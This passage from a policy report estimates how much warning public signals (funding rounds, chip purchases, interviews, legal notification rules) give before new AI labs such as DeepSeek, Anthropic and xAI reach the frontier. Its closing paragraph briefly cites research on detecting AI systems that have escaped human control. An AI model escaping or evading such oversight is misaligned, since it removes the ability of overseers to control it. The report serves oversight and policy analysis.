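The list is probably incomplete, and the missing labs are more likely to be failures, because successful labs are hard to overlook. StepFun, a Chinese lab that introduced its first models in March 2024, and Liquid AI, an American company that has focused on small models, would both probably qualify for it. Neither had a model in Epoch AI's index by July 2026. Adding them as labs that have not arrived would lower the stricter three-year share from 35% to 31%.

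The calculation also assumes that the newer labs will go on to arrive at the same rate as the older ones. So far none of them has, but this is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it seems. Public observers have followed all 12 of the labs with first signals up to 2023 for at least three years. On the stricter reading, three of these 12 had arrived by Reflection's present age, four by Thinking Machines' and five by SSI's. If the new labs had the same chances, the probability that all three would still be waiting is:

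9/12 × 8/12 × 7/12 = 29%

The figure is 8% on the generous reading. The newer labs may well be slower to produce a competitive model, but three labs are too few to show this.

### How often a large funding round was a false alarm

The 12 older labs also give a rough estimate of how often a competitive model follows when a lab that intends to train general-purpose models raises at least $100 million. DeepSeek had no funding round in this period, which leaves 11 labs. Four of them (Anthropic, Mistral, Moonshot and xAI) later passed the six-month test, and three more may have. The false-alarm rate, meaning the share that did not pass, was therefore between 4 in 11 and 7 in 11, or 36 to 64%.

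The labs that succeeded did not reliably raise more money than those that failed. Inflection raised well over $1 billion and Adept $415 million, while Mistral had raised about €490 million by the end of 2023, seven months before its first competitive model. The five labs still trying have each raised at least $1 billion, but it is too early to count any of them as failures.

This rate applies only after someone has checked that the company intends to train general-purpose models. An agency that reacted to every large AI funding round would do much worse. According to Radical Ventures, the new labs pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion, a fraction of the money going into new AI models, and even this group includes companies that build models of physical environments.

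Some of the false alarms were still useful. The teams from Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Light Years Beyond went to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meituan respectively, and all four companies have since released their own large models. Radical Ventures describes a purchase by a larger company as the middle scenario for a new lab, between joining the frontier and closing down. An observer tracking new labs would have been right to drop Adept in June 2024, but should have added its team to the entry for Amazon.

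### Entrants with no founding to notice

Watching new companies also leads to the opposite error, because a strong model can come from a company that has existed for decades. Epoch AI's data include several such companies:

| Company | Model | Release | ECI score | Lag in months | Six-month test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 129.1 | 3.0 | Passes |
| Amazon | Nova Pro | 3 December 2024 | 123.9 | 20.7 | Fails |
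| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 12 December 2024 | 131.0 | 3.0 | Passes |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 6 April 2025 | 133.0 | 6.8 | Fails |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 152.6 | 4.6 | Passes |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 June 2026 | 143.1 | 14.1 | Fails |

Phi-4 is a small model that Microsoft trained largely on artificial data, so its score may overstate its ability. Meta had already passed with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, then fell behind and passed again with Muse Spark. Amazon's Nova Pro failed, but its Ergo model was just inside the limit two years later. An established company can therefore move in and out of range without anything resembling the start of a lab.

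These are large technology companies that any observer would watch anyway. Xiaomi and Meituan are harder cases. Xiaomi makes phones, household appliances and cars. Chinese media reported in December 2024 that it was building a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs, and the company released a small language model the following April. In March 2026 a strong Xiaomi model appeared anonymously on a website that sells access to many models, and some users guessed that DeepSeek had made it.

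A month later Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Xiaomi's next version, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, among the models that offered the most capability for their price, alongside Kimi K2.6. Xiaomi's model has no ECI score. If it was about as good as K2.6, it was roughly five months behind the frontier and passed 16 months after the cluster was reported. That is close to xAI's lead time, but the report was much weaker evidence of intent than Musk's purchase, because Xiaomi had many other uses for 10,000 GPUs, such as automating its cars and improving its phones.

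Meituan released its large model, LongCat-Flash, at the start of September 2025. In Meituan's own tests, the model was roughly level with Kimi K2. That would put it about 8.5 months behind, which fails the six-month test but is well within twelve months. Meituan had bought Light Years Beyond 26 months earlier. The purchase was a sign that Meituan might make a frontier model, although on a list of start-ups it would have looked like the end of an attempt to build one.

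An observer who watched only start-ups would have missed many of the arrivals. Alibaba, Microsoft and Meta have each passed the six-month test, and Amazon and Xiaomi probably have. Those five companies match the number of new labs with a firm or probable pass. The count of new labs also excludes Z.ai, which was founded in 2019 and whose GLM-5.1 passed in April 2026 with a lag of 4.6 months.

Z.ai is also the main Chinese example in Axios' June 2026 report that Chinese and Japanese models had drawn closer faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. Axios called Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.2, the most talked-about Chinese model of the moment. How close it was depends on the index. Axios cited an Artificial Analysis ranking that put it alongside GPT-5.5, then less than two months old. yaroslavvb matched it with GPT-5.4, for a lag of 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 narrowly fails on the ECI, where Gemini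 3 Pro had reached the same level 6.9 months earlier.

These surprises came from companies that were already known. The US government had put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its export blacklist in January 2025, 17 months before the Axios report. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, caused a different kind of surprise when it released Fugu Ultra, which switches between other developers' publicly available models, and said the system matched the best American ones. Sakana did not have to train a frontier model to do this, so observers could not have anticipated it from a chip order or a long training run.

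## How much usable warning the signals give

A long lead time is worthless if nobody notices the lab, and warning runs out once the model exists, even if the lab keeps it private. Usable warning allows for both:

usable warning = lead time − recognition delay − hidden interval

The recognition delay is the time from the first signal until outside observers treat the lab as a likely frontier developer. The hidden interval runs from the end of a model's training until the public learns what it can do. If the public learns this from the release itself, two of the dates cancel out:

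(release − first signal) − (recognition − first signal) − (release − end of training) = end of training − recognition

Keeping a finished model private for a year lengthens a lab's lead time but gives nobody more warning. The warning time is negative if observers recognise the lab only after it has trained the model.

Different groups of observers may recognize a lab at different times, so each group needs its own recognition date. The evidence should be a statement made at the time that either ranks the lab with the leading developers or shows that the lab intends to join them and can afford to. Later claims to have predicted the lab's rise don't count. The date training ended usually comes from the developer, often months later. Where the main training run can be separated from the rest of training, this report uses the end of the main run.

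### Anthropic: noticed early, model withheld

Anthropic's lead time was 26.4 months. An informed reader could have recognised it as a likely frontier developer from its scale signal, the funding round of 28 May 2021. That makes the recognition delay 4.9 months.

The hidden interval between training and release was much longer. Anthropic disclosed in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), six days before releasing Claude, that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that training ended that summer, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic's date is more direct evidence, though the two accounts may refer to different versions.

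| | Training ended in spring 2022 | Training ended around late August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Recognition delay | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Hidden interval | 9.4 to 12.4 | 6.5 |
| Usable warning in months | 9.1 to 12.1 | 15.0 |

Going by Anthropic's date, less than half of the lead time was usable. The company also wrote that it began deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which implies that Claude was ahead of them when it was new. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that an early release could have pushed other companies into launching models without proper safety checks, according to NDTV.

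Officials may have had less warning. On 4 May 2023, seven weeks after Claude's release, the White House invited Amodei to a meeting with the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI, a clear public sign that it ranked Anthropic among the leaders.

### DeepSeek: who noticed, and when

DeepSeek's lead time was 20.4 months, from High-Flyer's statement in April 2023 to the release of V3. DeepSeek has not said when V3's main training run ended. Post-training took about 1 to 1.5 months at Reflection and xAI, so the table uses an estimate of one month for the hidden interval between the end of that run and the release.

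| Observers | Date | Evidence | Recognition delay | Usable warning in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of Yu's interview, in Chinese | 23 May 2023 | 10,000 A100 chips and a plan to replicate GPT-4 | 1.3 | 18.1 |
| Specialist analysts | 7 May 2024 | SemiAnalysis names DeepSeek beside Meta, Google and Anthropic | 12.8 | 6.6 |
| A major newspaper | 9 June 2024 | The Financial Times profiles High-Flyer | 13.8 | 5.6 |
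| Readers of ChinaTalk, in English | 27 November 2024 | The newsletter calls it the Chinese lab to watch | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| US officials, in public | By 28 January 2025 | White House reactions to DeepSeek's success | 21.5 | −2.1 |

The date when specialists noticed DeepSeek is fairly firm. Patel and Nishball (2024) named DeepSeek in the subtitle of *OpenAI Is Doomed?* on the day V2 came out. Six days later, in *Import AI 372*, Clark (2024) called V2 surprisingly powerful and wrote that it competed with "other frontier systems". His examples were mostly open-weight models such as Llama 3, so this was weaker recognition than it sounds. S&P Global dates the first attention in Europe and the United States to DeepSeek's coding models of November 2023, but good coding models did not show that DeepSeek could reach the frontier.

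The Financial Times headlined its profile "The Chinese quant fund-turned-AI pioneer", according to the encyclopedia entry *High Flyer*. In a one-line summary of the newspaper's coverage, Ben's Bites' *How Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer Capital Management developed its DeepSeek-V2 open-source LLM* describes V2 as cheaper than its rivals and among the top models. A reader of a general newspaper therefore had five or six months to prepare. Yet Zhuang and Zhang's *What does rise of AI firm DeepSeek mean for US-China tech war* still called the company little-known even after its breakthrough.

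The longest warning, 18 months, was available only to people who had read one interview and believed it, and few people in China used it. ChinaTalk reported that the country's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024, and INSEAD Knowledge notes that the company was missing from that year's Hurun list of China's top 50 AI companies.

Officials in Washington reacted after the release. Fortune (2025) reported on 28 January that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was confident in the United States but warned against complacency. Officials had received a good estimate of the timing months before. The Washington Times (2025) quotes OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan, who said that before releasing its first reasoning model, the company told senior officials it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. Mulligan said OpenAI was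 surprised that the first lab to do so was Chinese.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told a House subcommittee that DeepSeek's research had been public and its reliance on American chips known, "and yet its impact caught Washington off guard" (Fist 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). He blamed a lack of technical staff, which he said forced the first official response to rely on DeepSeek's own account of its models' abilities. He was arguing for a government team to do such analysis, and intelligence agencies may have known more than officials admitted in public. But his explanation fits the dates better than secrecy does, since specialists had recognised DeepSeek more than eight months earlier.

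The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* argues that DeepSeek's rise may have been predictable from official recognition, links to research centres and a network of capable affiliates. Its figures show that some of these signs would have done little to narrow the search. High-Flyer's technology company was a state-certified "high-tech enterprise" in 2020, but so were 8,462 others in the same province, and by 2023 the province had 13,191. DeepSeek's Beijing company was also one of 30 main drafters of a national data-security standard, but that was a poor guide to who was training large models. The foundation also found more specific clues, such as a job advert from September 2024 offering the use of a top GPU cluster.

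### How long finished models stay hidden

Established labs have also kept finished models private for long periods. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, outsiders judged OpenAI by GPT-3.5, although the company had already had GPT-4, which was about 7 ECI points better, for at least three months.

| Model | End of training | Public learns what it can do | Hidden interval in months |
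|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, first version | Spring or summer 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 6.5 to 12.4 |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 6.5 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About late April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | About 2 |
| Grok 3 | Early January 2025 | 17 February 2025 | About 1.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use by late February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | About 1.5 or more |

The date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet follows from Fist's statement that its training reportedly ended about eight months before DeepSeek released V3. Fist therefore put DeepSeek eight months behind the leaders. The gap between the two models' releases is just over six months.

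The more recent intervals are shorter, probably because competition has made labs less willing to wait. But five models, chosen because someone disclosed the dates, aren't enough to establish a trend.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it published test results but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model with that ability for many months. In both cases, the public learned what the model could do before being able to use it, and only because the company chose to announce it.

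A lab that plans no early release may never make such an announcement, and then a measure based on releases fails. Suppose that observers recognise a lab in its fifth month and it finishes a competitive model in its twentieth. The usable warning is 15 months. If the lab keeps the model private, an outsider in month 30 may assume there is still time, although the lab finished the model ten months earlier. Similarly, Safe Superintelligence's 28.8 months without a release are a lower limit on its lead time, but they don't show how long it has gone without a competitive model.

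Labs can also use private models to speed up their own research. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider this the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They recommend that labs monitor it themselves, because outsiders working from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

### What the law would reveal

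Regulators could learn of a new lab's model before the public does if the lab had to notify them during development. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring this. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing in advance. The requirement applies regardless of the developer's revenue.

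The amount of warning depends on whether the two-week notice period starts when a training run passes 10^25 operations or when the lab settles its plan for the run. Grok-2's main run would have taken about 67 days on 15,000 chips and passed 10^25 operations on about day 22. If xAI had counted from that day and used the full two weeks, the Commission would have received notice on about day 36, with a month of training left. If xAI had counted from the day it settled the plan, the notice could have arrived before the run began.

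The Act has two gaps. It applies to developers that put models on the EU market, so a lab with no plans to release anything may owe no notice. And some competitive models fall below the threshold:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Inkling | 1.1 × 10^25 | Barely | No |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
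| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would first have to know about the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require developers to give notice when they start training a model. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries can cover unreleased models, but most new labs do not have to send them.

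New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and also targets large frontier developers, requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Neither law gives the state advance notice of a start-up's first big training run.

Revenue is a poor test for a new lab, because most of its money comes from investors. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion before it had sold anything. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a lab whose parent company has high revenue could meet the test from its first day. On that reading, xAI would probably have been covered in 2024 because Musk also controlled X (formerly Twitter), but Anthropic in 2023 and Mistral in 2024 would not have been.

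The United States briefly had a federal rule better suited to new entrants. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report planned or ongoing training above 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and this ended the reporting requirements (AEI, 2025). The order would not have covered a Chinese lab, and few models were large enough to qualify while it was in force. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first known model above 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which came out four weeks after the repeal.

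An agency notified of every model above a fixed compute threshold would soon need another way to pick out the new developers. Epoch AI's median projection was that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

### How long responses take

Even a well-timed warning is too short if the response takes longer.

| Response | Start | Finish | Months |
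|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging an evaluation | 29 August 2024: the US AI Safety Institute signs an agreement with Anthropic | 22 October 2024: Anthropic releases an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the institute has tested | 1.8 |
| Writing a rule | January 2025: a California senator introduces SB 53 | 1 January 2026: the law takes effect | About 12 |
| Changing export controls | 7 October 2022: the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China | 17 October 2023: it extends the restrictions to the H800 | 12.3 |

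The evaluation was quick because Anthropic wanted it. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the White House adviser Ben Buchanan stressed that the arrangement was voluntary and that only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed up. Without a developer's help, outsiders can test a model only after its release, and only if they can get it. The institute's successor published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1 was released for anyone to download.

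Twelve months would be fast for a law to go from proposal to taking effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect more than four years later, in August 2025.

Export controls have to take effect before a lab buys its chips, so they need the earliest warning. CSET says that Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the October 2022 rules, and that DeepSeek could plausibly have bought its H800s legally before the update a year later. SemiAnalysis also attributes the size of DeepSeek's cluster to the lag in the controls. High-Flyer's statement came six months before the update, so a faster response might have reduced DeepSeek's supply of H800s. But a faster response could not have affected the older cluster, since Liang started buying Nvidia chips in 2021, as Fortune reports. Buchanan recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan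 on AI and Cyber* that the original controls took most of two years to prepare.

The signals about Anthropic gave 9 to 12 months of usable warning, which would have been plenty of time to arrange tests and barely enough to pass a law at California's pace. Specialists had 6.6 months of warning about DeepSeek, which would have been enough to prepare an evaluation but not to pass a new law or introduce another round of export controls. US officials who first reacted in January 2025 could only respond to a model that already existed.

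How usable the signals are also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Between a third and two thirds of well-funded newcomers turn out to be false alarms. That rate is tolerable for opening talks with a lab or assigning an analyst to it, but signals this unreliable are a poor basis for restricting one company's chips.

### Can a new lab stay unseen?

Some people argue that training at the frontier needs too much money and hardware to escape notice, and rising costs support them. In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that frontier models of that year would cost around $1 billion to train and that the next generation might cost $10 billion. In Epoch AI's median projection, the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, and only about 11 notable models that year use more than a tenth of the largest model's compute. Epoch AI also thinks the public will probably know about the largest models of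 any period. Someone has to supply the chips, electricity and capital for projects of that size, and an observer would have only a few projects to follow.

The opposing view is that a lab no longer needs a visible project. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 was too small for satellites to detect reliably, MiniMax rented all its compute, and the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. Even for DeepSeek, which is now closely watched, hardware estimates vary widely. CSET cites Dylan Patel's figure of at least 20,000 Hopper chips, while ChinaTalk cited another Patel figure of more than 50,000.

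Both sides can be right, because they are often talking about different targets. The sceptics have the better case when the target is a fixed level of capability. If the training compute needed to reach that level falls to a third each year, matching GPT-4 after three years takes a twenty-seventh of its training compute, or about 7.8 × 10^23 operations. About 400 H800s could do that in 90 days, at a rental cost of $1.3 million to $2.6 million. Outsiders should not expect to detect a run that small. An agency concerned with a particular dangerous ability, rather than with who is near the frontier, can therefore expect less warning as time passes.

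The six-month test gets harder to pass as the leaders use more compute. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, so a newcomer that needs a fixed share of the leader's compute also needs 4.6 times as much each year. DeepSeek-V3 and Reflection's Beam took about the same pretraining compute, but V3 passed the test in December 2024 and Beam probably failed it almost two years later. Efficiency gains have not so far made it easier for newcomers to keep up, although a breakthrough that the leaders had not yet adopted could change that.

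DeepSeek's plans, main cluster and research were all public before V3, so it is weaker evidence that labs can develop strong models in secret than its reputation suggests. Every lab known to have reached the frontier left public traces first. But we wouldn't know about a lab that trained a strong model and told nobody, so this shows only that reaching the frontier without public warning is rare among labs that eventually release something.

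A secretive group could suppress most of the signals it produces itself, including announcements, research papers, public job adverts and the release. With a private backer, it could also avoid a reported funding round. Hiding a very large data centre, the departure of well-known researchers, or dealings with the companies that supply its chips, cloud computing and power would be much harder. Those suppliers' records are mostly private, though. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. They found that open sources can reveal anomalies and build a case for access to closed records, but can't replace those records.
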